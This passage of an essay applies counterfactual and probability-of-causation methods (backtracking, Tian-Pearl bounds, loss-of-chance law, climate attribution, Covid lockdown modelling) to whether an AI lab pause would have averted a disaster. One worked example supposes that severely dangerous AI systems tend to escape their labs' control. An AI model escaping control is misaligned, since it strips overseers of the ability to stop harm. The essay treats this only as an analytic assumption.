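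To apply this to the quiet warning, suppose labs can also pause out of their own caution. Since they didn't pause, we know the warning was quiet and the labs were not cautious. Suppose that in the imagined history the warning has a 20% chance of being loud and the labs have an independent 5% chance of being cautious. As before, the government acts only if the warning is loud.

| Imagined background | Probability | Do the labs pause? | Is there a disaster? |
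|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet warning, incautious labs | 76% | No | Yes |
| Loud warning, incautious labs | 19% | Yes | No |
| Quiet warning, cautious labs | 4% | Yes | Yes |
| Loud warning, cautious labs | 1% | Yes | No |

The labs pause in the last three rows, which add up to 24%. There is no disaster in 20 of those 24 points, so the probability of no disaster given a pause is 20/24, or 83%. If we swap the two starting probabilities, so that caution is the likelier reason for a pause, this probability drops to 5/24, or 21%. The surgical answer is zero in both cases because there is still no warning.

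Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp's (2015) method for choosing the starting probabilities. Each background factor keeps its actual value with probability s, and otherwise its value is drawn again at the usual rates. If s is one half, 40% of warnings are loud, and 10% of labs are cautious, we get the 20% and 5% used here. But we couldn't learn s from any record of the case.

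A more serious limitation of backtracking is that it gives the same answer for some different causal structures. In the simpler model, labs pause only after a loud warning. If the government would have acted because the labs paused, without hearing the warning itself, the backtracking answer is still yes, but the surgical answer changes from no to yes, because a pause would now have led the government to act. Finding out whether the labs' decision made the difference therefore requires the surgical reading, along with evidence about how ministers would have reacted to a pause.

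Backtracking can also fail to give an answer. If no possible background would have made the labs pause, then no history that obeys the equations contains a pause.

In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) allow different degrees of backtracking. On their definition, roughly, A caused B if, with some true fact held fixed, B would not have happened without A. Holding all the background conditions fixed rules out backtracking, while holding only some of A's own causes fixed allows a little. For example, we could hold the quiet warning fixed and let the labs' caution vary.

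One of their examples shows why backtracking is risky when we assign responsibility. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it before Billy's arrives. Suppose that the closest history in which Billy doesn't throw is one in which Suzy doesn't either. The bottle doesn't break in that history, so Billy's throw counts as a cause of the breakage, although his rock never hit the bottle.

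### When people backtrack

Historians may have good reason to backtrack. Julian Reiss (2009), whom von Kügelgen and colleagues discuss, argues that historians consider only conditions that were likely at the time and don't introduce their suppositions by a miracle.

Psychologists have found that people switch between the two readings. Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues (2013) found that most participants didn't backtrack when asked directly about an imagined event's effects, but were more likely to when explicitly asked to consider its causes. Lance Rips and Brian Edwards (2013) found that people use the context, the exact wording and how deterministic the mechanism is to infer how the imagined event would most likely have come about, then backtrack or not accordingly. Jung-Ho Han and colleagues (2014) suggest that people prefer to backtrack if and only if doing so makes the claim true. Lewis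 similarly thought that cooperative listeners choose a reading on which the speaker could be right.

The order of an inquiry's questions could therefore influence its witnesses' answers. Experts who have just explained why the labs didn't pause may already be imagining a louder warning when asked whether a pause would have helped.

Backtracking made the pause look better in the warning example, but it can also make a pause look worse. Suppose labs pause only when their tests reveal a severe danger. A pause would prevent 90% of the disasters that ordinary systems would otherwise cause, but only 20% of those from severely dangerous systems, which tend to escape the labs' control before anyone can stop them. The labs tested an ordinary system, carried on, and suffered a disaster. If we keep the system the same, a pause would have had a 90% chance of preventing the disaster. If we backtrack,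 we infer that the labs would have paused only if the system had been severely dangerous, so the chance drops to 20%. Someone who uses the 20% figure to defend the labs is judging a pause on a more dangerous system than the one that caused the harm.

### Was a pause possible in 2023?

The same ambiguity affects arguments about whether the pause the Future of Life Institute called for was politically possible. Leahy and Gabe complain that too many of the investors, politicians and AI safety researchers they spoke to thought a halt would be good but infeasible, and so publicly asked for less. *RSPs are pauses done right* puts more of the blame on the campaign, arguing that labs and governments didn't know how to respond to such a vague demand. It favours responsible scaling policies, in which labs commit in advance to add safeguards or stop if their models become too dangerous.

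On the surgical reading, we impose the pause but leave the politics of 2023 as they were. Labs that didn't want to stop still don't want to, so they might cheat, lobby for an early end or rush to catch up afterwards. On the backtracking reading, we imagine a 2023 in which labs and governments were worried enough to pause. They would probably have done other things too, such as passing safety laws, which makes the pause look more effective. But if only a serious accident or a frightening new model would have worried them that much, the imagined world may have been more dangerous to begin with.

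The two readings are easy to combine unfairly. An advocate who is told that a pause was infeasible might reply that we can suppose one anyway, and then assume that everyone would have cooperated with it. An opponent might assume that only an accident could have led to a pause, and then count that accident among the harms of pausing.

Fernandes (2024), in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, proposes going back to a time when the hypothetical event had a reasonable probability, and then asking how probable the outcome was given that event. If a worldwide pause was already hopeless by March 2023, we would have to go back further, perhaps to before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Starting earlier leaves more history that could have gone differently, which makes the answer less certain.

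We can avoid part of the dispute by imagining that someone made a different decision that was open to them. For example, the Future of Life Institute could have named a limit on computation, and an organisation to enforce it, in its open letter. If this had a 5% chance of leading to a worldwide pause, and such a pause had a 60% chance of preventing some later disaster, the better letter would have had only a 3% chance of preventing the disaster in this way. People who defend the 60% and 3% figures could both be right, because the first figure is about the decision to pause and the second is about the decision to write a better letter.

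### When hindsight belongs in the answer

An alternative history also has to include events after the decision, some of which would have changed and some of which wouldn't. A well-known example from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser helps to separate them. You bet on heads while a fair coin is in the air, and by pure chance it lands tails. It seems clear that you would have won if you had bet on tails, because your bet couldn't have affected the coin. Everyone Bennett polled about a similar bet agreed that the other bet would have won. Lewis acknowledged that the case seems to conflict with giving no weight to resemblances between the alternative history and the actual one after the decision.

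The coin is also a problem for anyone who judges counterfactuals only by the chances beforehand. Brian Skyrms defended one such view, the prior-propensity account, which Phillips groups with other theories based on conditional probability. Ahmed describes the simple version in *Out of the Closet*. We go back to a time when the supposed event still had some chance of happening, and use the chance that the outcome had then, given that event. On this view, a bet on tails had a 50% chance of winning, so we should be only 50% confident that you would have won. It is hard to see why changing the bet should make the result of the toss uncertain again, though one could accept the 50% figure and insist that the coin might have landed differently.

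In *Counterfactuals*, Edgington (2008) uses hindsight as well as the prior chances to assess a counterfactual. In her example, her car breaks down on the way to the airport and she misses her flight. She tells the mechanic that if she had caught it, she would be halfway to Paris by now. The mechanic has just heard on the radio that the plane crashed, and replies that she would be dead. The mechanic is right, even though her chance of arriving safely had been excellent, because a rare chance event brought the plane down and her presence on board would not have affected it.

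Edgington's rule is to start from a time when the supposed event was still possible, then take the chance of the outcome given that event and any later facts that affect the outcome but don't causally depend on the event. She argues that we should include these later facts because they help us reach true conclusions. For example, someone surprised to see her alive could reason that she must have missed the plane, because she would have died if she had caught it.

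Suppose a lab stores an AI model with a cloud company, and thieves steal it. A critic says the model would have been safe with another company, where the risk of theft looked like only 1%. It then emerges that a faulty update exposed every customer's files at the other company in the same week, and thieves copied them all. If the lab's choice didn't affect the update or the thieves, the thieves would almost certainly have copied the model there too. An inquiry into what would have happened should take the update into account, even though the lab couldn't have known about it when it chose.

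Philosophers disagree about which later facts we may keep. Schaffer (2004), in *Counterfactuals, causal independence*, keeps those that are causally independent of the supposed event, while Noordhof (2005), in *Morgenbesser's coin, counterfactuals and independence*, defends a test based on probabilistic independence. The two tests can give different answers. Suppose a coin lands tails. If somebody else had tossed it, the chance of tails would still have been 50%, so the probability doesn't depend on who tosses. But it would have been a different toss, and we have no reason to expect the same result.

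The causal test seems safer for AI cases. After a six-month delay, a lab would have carried out a different training run. Even if every run has the same 10% chance of producing a dangerous flaw, we can't assume that the delayed run would have had the flaw that appeared in the actual one.

Fewer facts pass the causal test the further we get from the change. Lewis imagines that pressing the button makes Nixon's memoirs slightly more sanctimonious, which affects a few hundred readers and eventually changes some of their important decisions. If there had been a worldwide pause in 2023, an attacker in 2026 would have faced different models and defences, so we couldn't assume they would have chosen the same target. We could still assume that an earthquake that struck in 2024 would have happened anyway.

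### How rivals would have responded

People who defend a lab's decision to carry on often say that its rivals would have taken advantage of a pause. A critic might answer by assuming that the rivals would have behaved exactly as they did. That assumption is reasonable only if the pause wouldn't have affected the rivals.

In a structural causal model, a rival that watches the lab has its own equation, in which its behaviour depends partly on the lab's decision. When we intervene to make the lab pause, we leave that equation in place, so the rival may respond. To hold the rival's behaviour fixed, we need a second intervention, and we are then asking what the pause would have done without any reaction from the rival. Halpern and Pass use a similar technique to separate routes of influence. In their example, they hold fixed how reliable a loan applicant seems to study how gender affects the decision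 through salary.

Kment's *Counterfactuals and Explanation* proposes that we give weight to a shared fact only if it has the same explanation in both histories. Suppose a lab's rival released a model in June. If the rival was following a schedule set the year before, we can keep the June release in the alternative history. If it was responding to a model the lab launched in May, a pause would have removed its reason for the release, and we have to work out what it would have done instead.

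Whether a policy would have changed how other actors behaved can affect the final probability. Suppose a disaster came from one lab's system, a pause by this lab would certainly have prevented it, and a rival's system caused no harm. If the pause wouldn't have affected the rival, we can assume the rival's system would have remained harmless, so the disaster would certainly have been avoided. But suppose there was a 40% chance that the rival would have rushed to take the lead, and that rushing would have carried a 15% risk of a similar disaster. The chance of avoiding any such disaster is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.15 = 94%.

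Estimates of how others would have behaved are usually tentative. *We're not ready*, an essay from October 2023, guesses with little confidence that one form of pause would be bad.

Someone who assumes that rivals would also have paused, because they would all have heard the same loud warning, is backtracking, since the warning would have come before the pause. Allowing rivals to respond to the pause doesn't involve backtracking, because their response comes after it.

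### Choosing and reporting a reading

To judge whether a decision caused a harm, we should use the surgical reading with a realistic lead-in. The alternative history departs from the real one only as early as needed to make a different decision credible. If several routes to that decision are similarly likely, we consider more than one. Everything before the departure stays as it was. After it, we keep a fact only if the different decision wouldn't have affected it, and we let rivals, governments and everyone else respond to the change.

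Backtracking suits other questions, such as what would have had to be different for the labs to pause, or what a pause would have revealed about the danger. Even then, a surgical claim about the earlier event is often clearer. For example, we can say that a loud warning would have prevented the disaster, rather than that a pause would have prevented it because the warning would have been loud.

Anyone who reports a conclusion should include the following:

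- what would have led to the different decision, and when
- what else that earlier change would have affected
- which later facts the investigator kept, and why the decision wouldn't have affected them
- how rivals and governments would have responded

If the two readings give different answers, the report should contain both. For the quiet warning, an investigator could write: "Given how quiet the warning was, a pause by the labs would not have prevented the disaster, because the government would still have done nothing. A loud warning would have prevented it, because the labs and the government would both have acted."

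## Calculating whether the decision made the difference

After deciding what would have led to a pause and what the pause would have left unchanged, an investigator still has to judge how likely the pause would have been to change the outcome. That probability is 1/3 in model A and 1 in model B, and experiments can't determine which model is correct. They do show that the probability is at least 1/3, and in some cases similar bounds are narrow enough to settle the question.

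### Necessity and sufficiency

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define three quantities, which differ in what we already know about the case. For a decision about pausing, they are:

- **Probability of necessity (PN):** the labs carried on and a disaster followed. How likely is it that a pause would have averted it?
- **Probability of sufficiency (PS):** the labs paused and no disaster followed. How likely is it that carrying on would have led to one?
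- **Probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS):** we know neither the decision nor the outcome. How likely is it that disaster would follow if the labs carried on, but not if they paused?

We need PN to judge whether labs are to blame for a disaster, and PS to judge whether a pause deserves credit when no disaster came. PNS is the saved type's share of all incidents. Every saved incident ends either in disaster after the labs carry on or without one after they pause, so PNS = P(carried on, disaster) × PN + P(paused, no disaster) × PS.

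PN can be high when PS is tiny. *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of someone who fires a gun in a public place that looks deserted and hits a person a kilometre away. PN is close to 1, because the victim would be unhurt if nobody had fired. PS is close to 0, because such a shot almost never hits anyone. Likewise, a lab can't show that it didn't cause a disaster by pointing out that its action hardly ever leads to one, though that may bear on whether it was careless.

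### Where the bounds come from

Suppose again that disaster follows 30% of incidents when labs carry on and 20% when they pause, and that their choice is unrelated to the incident's response type. Let d be the unknown share of incidents that are doomed. The doomed and saved types together make up the 30%, so the saved share is 30% − d. The doomed and harmed types make up the 20%, so the harmed share is 20% − d. The safe type makes up the remaining 50% + d. No share can be negative, so d is between 0 and 20%, and the saved share (PNS) is between 10% and 30%.

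If the labs carried on and a disaster followed, the incident was either doomed or saved. These types make up 30% of incidents, and the saved type alone makes up between 10% and 30%, so PN is between 1/3 and 1. If the labs paused and there was no disaster, the incident was either saved or safe. These types make up 80% of incidents, so PS is between 1/8 and 3/8. Since even 3/8 is less than half, a pause that no disaster followed probably didn't avert one.

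More generally, let p₁ be the risk when labs carry on and p₀ the risk when they pause. Then:

- PN is between max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ and min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁.
- PS is between max(0, p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) and min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

Tian and Pearl found that these bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further data or assumptions.

### Could a pause cause a disaster?

The usual further assumption is monotonicity, which here means that a pause never causes a disaster that carrying on would have avoided. The harmed share is then zero, so d is 20%. PN is 1/3 and PS is 1/8, the lowest values in their ranges.

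Hannart and colleagues defend this assumption for heatwaves and greenhouse gases. It would be violated only if, under some conditions, a heatwave would occur without the emissions but adding them, with all else equal, would prevent it. They consider this physically unrealistic for many kinds of extreme weather.

It is much easier to imagine a pause causing a disaster, since it might let a careless rival catch up or delay an urgent fix. Unlike greenhouse gases, which act through physics, a pause acts partly through people who can take advantage of it. Whether monotonicity is plausible therefore depends on the outcome we are asking about. A pause in one lab's training run could hardly cause an accident during that run, but if the outcome is any similar accident at any lab within three years, we have to consider how rivals would respond.

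Data can refute monotonicity, the assumption that pauses never cause disasters, but can't establish it. If the assumption holds, making every lab carry on can't result in fewer disasters than letting labs choose, and making every lab pause can't result in more. An experiment that found otherwise would refute it. But even if the results fit, as Dawid and colleagues point out, some pauses could still have caused disasters, because nobody can observe the same case both with and without a pause.

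If the 30% and 20% are settled, the possibility that pauses backfire makes it more likely that a pause would have prevented this disaster. Labs that cite backfiring in their defence may not realise this. Every incident in which a pause would have caused a disaster has to be balanced by another in which it would have prevented one. If pauses backfire in 5% of incidents, the saved share rises from 10% to 15%, and PN rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The possibility of backfiring is still a good reason to doubt that pauses reduce the risk by as much as 10 points in the first place.

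A weaker assumption is that incidents that would end in disaster without a pause are more likely than others to end in disaster with one. This seems reasonable if some systems are more fragile than others. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (Chaoge, Han and colleagues, 2026) recommends assuming this kind of positive dependence when monotonicity is too strong. Then at least 30% × 20% = 6% of incidents are doomed, so at most 24% are saved, and PN is between 33% and 80%.

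### The drug lawsuit

So far we have assumed that labs' choices are unrelated to the response type. If they are related, records of those choices can tell us more than an experiment alone. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over the death of Mr A, who took a drug to relieve a symptom of his disease. There are two sources of data:

| | Trial: drug | Trial: no drug | Own choice: drug | Own choice: no drug |
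|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 | 16 | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Survivors per 1,000 | 984 | 986 | 998 | 972 |

The manufacturer argues that the drug hardly raises the death rate. Mr A's side replies that the trial covered patients in general, whereas he chose the drug himself and died. If we used only the trial and assumed monotonicity, we would put PN at (16 − 14)/16, or 12.5%.

Outside the trial, 2,000 patients chose for themselves whether to take the drug, and half took it. According to the trial, 28 of the 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken it (14 in every 1,000). But 28 patients died among those who avoided the drug, so none of the 1,000 who took it would have died without it. Two of those 1,000 did die, and both would have lived without the drug, so PN is 1, with or without monotonicity. This is because terminally ill patients avoided the drug, and only people who would otherwise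 have survived took it.

To obtain the general bounds, Tian and Pearl split each of the four response types according to what the person actually chose. That makes eight unknown shares, and a computer can find the lowest and highest PN consistent with both sources of data. If x is taking the drug, x′ is not taking it, y is death and y′ is survival, then:

- PN is at least [P(y) − P(y under x′)] / P(x, y), or 0 if that is negative.
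- PN is at most [P(y′ under x′) − P(x′, y′)] / P(x, y), or 1 if that is larger.

The first numerator is the actual death rate minus the death rate if nobody took the drug.

A small change in the trial data would remove the certainty in this example. If 15 in every 1,000 untreated trial patients had died instead of 14, we would expect 30 deaths among the 2,000 patients if nobody took the drug. Two of those deaths would be among the people who actually took it. These may or may not be the same two people who died after taking the drug, so PN could be anything from 0 to 1.

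Records of labs' choices could help in the same way. Suppose labs carried on after 500 incidents, 120 of which ended in disaster, and paused after another 500, 160 of which ended in disaster. Pausing looks dangerous in these invented records, perhaps only because labs paused mainly when they had found something alarming. Suppose we also know that if labs had paused after all 1,000 incidents, 200 would have ended in disaster. Of those 200, 160 are incidents after which labs did pause, so the other 40 are incidents after which they carried on. Pausing would therefore have prevented at least 80 of the 120 disasters that happened when labs carried on, so PN is at least 2/3. But nobody has assigned pauses to AI labs at random, so we would have to estimate the 200 in some other way. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) also explains that such records add nothing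 if the choice is unrelated to the response type.

Tian and Pearl use the same table to show why PS matters for decisions. Mr B has survived without the drug and is thinking of taking it. His risk of dying from it is between 0.2% and 3.1%. Neither the 0.2% death rate among people who chose the drug nor the 1.6% rate in the trial can be taken as his risk, because his choice and his survival so far are both evidence about his response type. The range assumes his susceptibility stays the same, and Tian and Pearl warn that similar assumptions are less safe in economics, where conditions change quickly. They are also less safe for AI labs, whose systems and rivals can change within months.

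### The doubled-risk rule

Dawid and colleagues emphasise that PN can remain uncertain even with ideal data about effects. In the aspirin trial, 30% of patients recovered with aspirin and 12% without, so between 18% and 30% of patients would recover only with aspirin. The probability that aspirin cured Ann is therefore between 60% and 100%, and a larger trial would not narrow that range.

*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* sets out three conditions on which even that range depends. The treated and untreated people in the data have to be comparable, and Ann has to be comparable with them. We also have to know enough about Ann that her decision to take aspirin adds no information about how she would respond. An inquiry would need the same conditions to hold for an AI lab and the labs it is compared with.

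To meet the civil courts' "more likely than not" standard, a claimant needs a PN above 1/2. The lower bound on PN is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, p₁/p₀, so if the defendant's action more than doubled the risk, PN is above 1/2, whether or not monotonicity holds. For example, a French study of more than a million diabetic patients found that those who took the drug benfluorex were 3.1 times as likely to go to hospital with heart valve disease. If this figure reflects the drug's effect and applies to a particular patient with the disease, the probability that the drug caused it is at least 68%.

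Courts sometimes also make the mistake of applying the rule in reverse, rejecting a claim because the risk less than doubled. In the pause example, carrying on raises the risk by only half, from 20% to 30%, but PN could still be anywhere from 1/3 to 1. A court may rule that the claimant, who has the burden of proof, hasn't proved causation. But it shouldn't conclude that carrying on probably made no difference unless it has grounds for assuming monotonicity or other evidence about the case.

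Statistics of this kind can almost never rule out that a lab caused a rare disaster. The upper bound on PN is below 1 only when the risks with and without a pause add up to more than 100%. Otherwise, PN could be as high as 1 even if carrying on had no average effect on the risk. Dawid and colleagues sympathise with a judge who learns that the probability of causation is between 0.4 and 0.8 and has to rule for one side. An inquiry can publish the range because it doesn't have to choose.

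### When nobody can prove causation

Some courts compensate people for losing a chance of a better outcome. In the English case *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay in referring a patient reduced the patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. He would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment, and the House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts accepted such claims in medical cases. It multiplied the full damages by the reduction in the patient's chance of survival. With Gregg's figures, the award would be 17% of the full damages.

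Under loss of chance, a court doesn't have to decide what would have happened in a particular case, but the share of damages it awards isn't an estimate of PN. In the pause example, carrying on reduces the chance of avoiding disaster from 80% to 70%, so each victim would receive 10% of full damages. If labs carry on after 100 incidents, about 30 end in disaster, and the labs pay the equivalent of full damages for three. But pausing would have reduced the number of disasters by ten. To make the labs pay for ten, a court would have to award each victim a third of full damages, which is the lower bound on PN.

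Another solution is to presume causation unless the defendant disproves it. Under the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), on defective products, a claimant normally has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, according to the European Parliament. But Mondaq's *Defective by design* explains that courts presume causation if a product is defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes. They also presume a defect, causation or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. Machine learning, for example, could create such difficulties.

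Law firm Freshfields' *Product risks today* notes that defendants can rebut these presumptions, but warns that courts may use them to avoid examining difficult evidence. The bounds on PN suggest rebuttal could be hard. If the harm is rare, a manufacturer can't rule out causation with population statistics alone and needs evidence about how this particular harm came about.

As of 5 December 2026, the directive does not apply to any product. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December, and member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and that twelve other countries had drafts. Finland and Sweden had proposed wording that might make the presumption for complex cases easier to use, and courts may have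 to decide whether the directive allows that.

The new rules cover software, including AI, but they concern product defects, so they wouldn't by themselves make a lab liable for failing to join a pause. Presuming that a defect caused the harm doesn't make it more probable that it did, so an inquiry into what happened shouldn't rely on a presumption.

Courts sometimes also choose the alternative history on policy grounds. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* describes government lawsuits against tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers. The companies could argue that smokers die younger and so cost health services less. Courts have usually refused to hear this defence, and compare the actual costs with those in an imagined world where people live just as long but are healthier because they smoke less. A lab could similarly argue that a disaster it caused led to useful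 safety laws, and a court might refuse to count those laws in its favour.

### A heatwave that happened once

Climate scientists also study single events that nobody can repeat. According to the Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change*, they usually ask whether climate change made an event more likely, and by how much, rather than whether it caused the event, because in most cases the event could have happened anyway.

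Hannart and colleagues think this is too cautious. They reanalysed a study of the European heatwave of 2003, defined as a summer at least 1.6°C warmer than average across Europe. Climate simulations gave ranges of estimates for how often such summers occur, and the researchers chose once in 125 years with human influence and once in 1,250 years without it. The yearly risks are then 0.8% and 0.08%. PN is 1 − 0.08/0.8 = 0.9, so this heatwave would very probably not have happened without the emissions. PS is only 0.0072, because such a summer is rare in any given year even with the emissions.

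They argue that people who say no single weather event can be attributed to climate change, because every event has several causes, are assuming that a cause must be sufficient as well as necessary. The emissions were very probably necessary for the 2003 heatwave but nowhere near sufficient. This doesn't depend on monotonicity, since without it 0.9 becomes the lower bound on the probability that the emissions were necessary. The 0.9 is only illustrative, however. The simulations gave overlapping ranges for the time between such summers, 100 to 1,000 years with human influence and 350 to 2,500 years without it.

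The answer also changes with the definition of the event. For at least one such heatwave in 200 years, the risks become about 80% with the emissions and 15% without them, and PN and PS are both about 0.8. Hannart and colleagues assume a constant yearly risk for simplicity, and acknowledge that this is unrealistic. The same calculation for AI accidents would give different answers for "a breach this year" and "any breach by 2030", and a constant risk would be hard to justify while models and defences kept changing.

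Physicists can run a climate model without the emissions, but nobody has a comparable model of AI labs. To simulate the AI industry without a particular decision, we would need to predict how companies and governments would have responded.

### Narrowing the range

More detailed data can narrow the bounds even if we don't assume monotonicity. Kuroki and Cai (2006), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, divide cases into groups, such as by age or sex, calculate the bounds within each group and then combine them.

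An example from Dawid and colleagues shows why this works. A treatment doubles the overall recovery rate from 18% to 36%, so the probability that it caused a treated patient's recovery is at least 50%. But the patients fall into two equally large groups. The treatment reduces recovery from 24% to 12% in the first and increases it from 12% to 60% in the second. If we know that the patient belongs to the second group, the lower bound rises to 80%. Even if we don't know the patient's group, the lower bound rises to 67%, because five in six of the treated patients who recover come from the second group. To do the same for pauses, we would need to know how much they reduce the risk for different kinds of system or lab.

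Information about intermediate steps can lower the upper bound. Suppose aspirin works entirely by triggering some change in the body. The change occurs in 25% of people who take aspirin and 2.5% of people who don't. Of those who have the change, 90% recover, compared with 10% of those who don't. These figures give the same recovery rates as before, 30% and 12%, but the probability that aspirin cured Ann is now between 60% and 76% instead of between 60% and 100%. Dawid and colleagues found that population data on such steps never raise the lower bound, so in a lawsuit such data can only help the defendant. For a pause, the intermediate step might be engineers finding a flaw. We would then need to know how often they find it with and without a pause, and how often disaster follows in each case.

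Researchers rarely have all this information in one dataset. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) shows how to combine separate data sources and incomplete knowledge of the causal structure. For example, one regulator might record the type of model in each incident, and another the size of the lab. An investigator could use both even if nobody had linked the records, but would still need estimates of the risk with and without a pause for each type of model and each size of lab.

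A decision may also have more than two options. Labs could all carry on, the careful ones could pause, or they could all pause, and the result could be no harm, a minor accident or a disaster. Earlier methods needed a separate unknown for every combination of response type and actual decision, or 15,625 unknowns for five options and five outcomes. Shu and Li prove that simple formulas give the sharpest possible bounds for any number of options and outcomes. To use them, we would need the probability of every relevant outcome under every relevant option, with different kinds of pause treated as separate options.

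Chaoge and colleagues deal with outcomes that vary in size, such as financial losses. Suppose labs carried on, an accident cost more than $100 million, and an inquiry asks whether a pause would have kept the loss below $10 million. Suppose also that losses exceed $100 million in 10% of incidents without a pause and 5% with one, and exceed $10 million in 8% of incidents with a pause. If a pause never increases the loss (monotonicity), the probability that it would have kept this loss below $10 million is between 1 − 8/10 = 20% and 1 − 5/10 = 50%. Monotonicity no longer gives a single answer, because a pause could have reduced the loss to, say, $50 million. The inquiry would need data on the size of losses with and without a pause, and would have to decide how much smaller a loss must be to count as prevention.

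All these methods require many comparable cases. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) calculates that researchers need at most 1,921 experimental cases and as many observational ones to estimate the bounds on PNS to within 5 percentage points. In its simulations, the average error was below 5 points with fewer than 300 of each. But PN is harder to estimate than PNS, because the formula for PN divides by the share of cases in which the labs carried on and disaster followed. If that share is 15%, an error of 5 points in the numerator becomes an error of 33 points in PN. An investigator studying a disaster that has happened only once has to rely mainly on evidence about how it came about.

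## Finding evidence for a history that happened once

To put bounds on PN, we need to know the risk of disaster both with and without a pause. We can't observe a world in which the labs paused and everything else stayed the same, so an investigator has to use a substitute, such as a simulation or the experience of another country.

Substitutes can mislead in several ways, as Wood and Wit (2021) explain in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, a critique of a Covid-19 model. Labs that paused might have been safer anyway (confounding). Labs in either group might have adopted another safeguard at the same time (contamination). A pause might also help some labs far more than others (impact heterogeneity), so the average effect could be a poor estimate of the effect on any one lab.

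### Simulating an earlier lockdown

On 16 March 2020, the British government advised people to keep their distance from one another, and a week later it ordered a lockdown. The official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, concluded in November 2025 that the lockdown should have started a week earlier. According to its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by about 23,000. The Inquiry's executive summary put the reduction at 48%.

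These figures come from a model built at Imperial College London, which Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) describe in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. The model divides the population of each of seven English regions by age and stage of the disease, from people who could still catch the virus to those who had recovered or died. Equations calculate how many people move between these groups each day. The number of new infections depends on how many people are infectious and how much contact they have with others.

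The researchers used the model in much the same way as Pearl's three steps of abduction, action and prediction:

1. **Fit the model to what happened.** They looked for values of the unknown quantities, such as how easily the virus spread and when each region's epidemic began, that made the model reproduce the recorded deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy and test results. Many combinations of values fitted reasonably well, so they kept a large sample of them.
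2. **Change the date.** They moved the start of the lockdown and kept the fitted values.
3. **Run the model again.** They counted the deaths under each combination, which gave a range as well as a central estimate.

With the earlier date, modelled deaths up to 1 July fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% credible interval of 15,900 to 38,400. The Inquiry's figure of 23,000 is the difference between the two central estimates. If we treat the 48,600 as fixed, the interval corresponds to between about 10,000 and 33,000 fewer deaths. Starting a week late would have increased deaths to 132,800. The model's estimate of the effect of ending the lockdown at a different time was much less certain. Ending it two weeks early would have added 9,400 deaths by December, but the interval ran from 6,300 fewer to 26,800 more.

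An earlier start makes such a large difference because the epidemic was growing exponentially. Neil Ferguson, who worked on the Imperial model, estimates in his evidence to the Inquiry, *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), that infections were doubling about every four days in mid-March. At that rate infections more than triple in a week, so the same measures a week earlier would have begun when the epidemic was less than a third of the size.

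A much simpler model gave an even larger effect. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, estimated growth directly from confirmed cases, without assuming anything about how infectious the virus was. Cases grew by about 21% a day at first and by 6% a day after the voluntary measures, then shrank by 4% a day after the lockdown. In their model, introducing both sets of measures a week earlier would have reduced cases by 74% and deaths by about 34,000 up to 1 June. But they assumed that the government's measures had caused both changes in growth. The Imperial model relies on a similar assumption, so the two studies don't confirm each other on whether the measures caused those changes.

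### Which measures came earlier?

The Inquiry's summary attributed the 23,000 fewer deaths to an earlier mandatory lockdown. Ed Humpherson, director general of the Office for Statistics Regulation, pointed out in a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that Imperial had not simulated an earlier lockdown alone. Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the simulation also moved the voluntary measures a week earlier. In the simulated history, people start keeping their distance on about 9 March and the lockdown follows on 16 March, whereas the Inquiry's summary describes a lockdown on 16 March without a week of voluntary measures before it.

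A rough calculation with Arnold and colleagues' growth rates suggests that moving only the lockdown would have reduced cases by about 40%, instead of 74%. The Inquiry also considered a different history, in which it thought earlier restrictions might have made a lockdown unnecessary.

Humpherson also objected to the summary saying that modelling "has established" the reduction. The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted in his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that "established" was too definite and noted that the main report used "estimated" and "could have". He added that the Imperial paper hadn't made clear that it also moved the voluntary measures. The Inquiry kept its conclusion that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives, because Hallett had relied on all the evidence, not only this model. That is a reasonable defence of "many thousands", but the other evidence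 doesn't make the figure of 23,000 more accurate.

### What if people were already staying at home?

Wood and Wit mainly object to how the Imperial model represents people's behaviour. A single line stands for everything that changed how much contact people had, including government measures, fear and the weather. The line can bend only on 12 dates, which the modellers chose to match government announcements and measures. If people began staying at home on 19 March because they were frightened, the model cannot show a change starting that day and may attribute it to the measures of 16 or 23 March.

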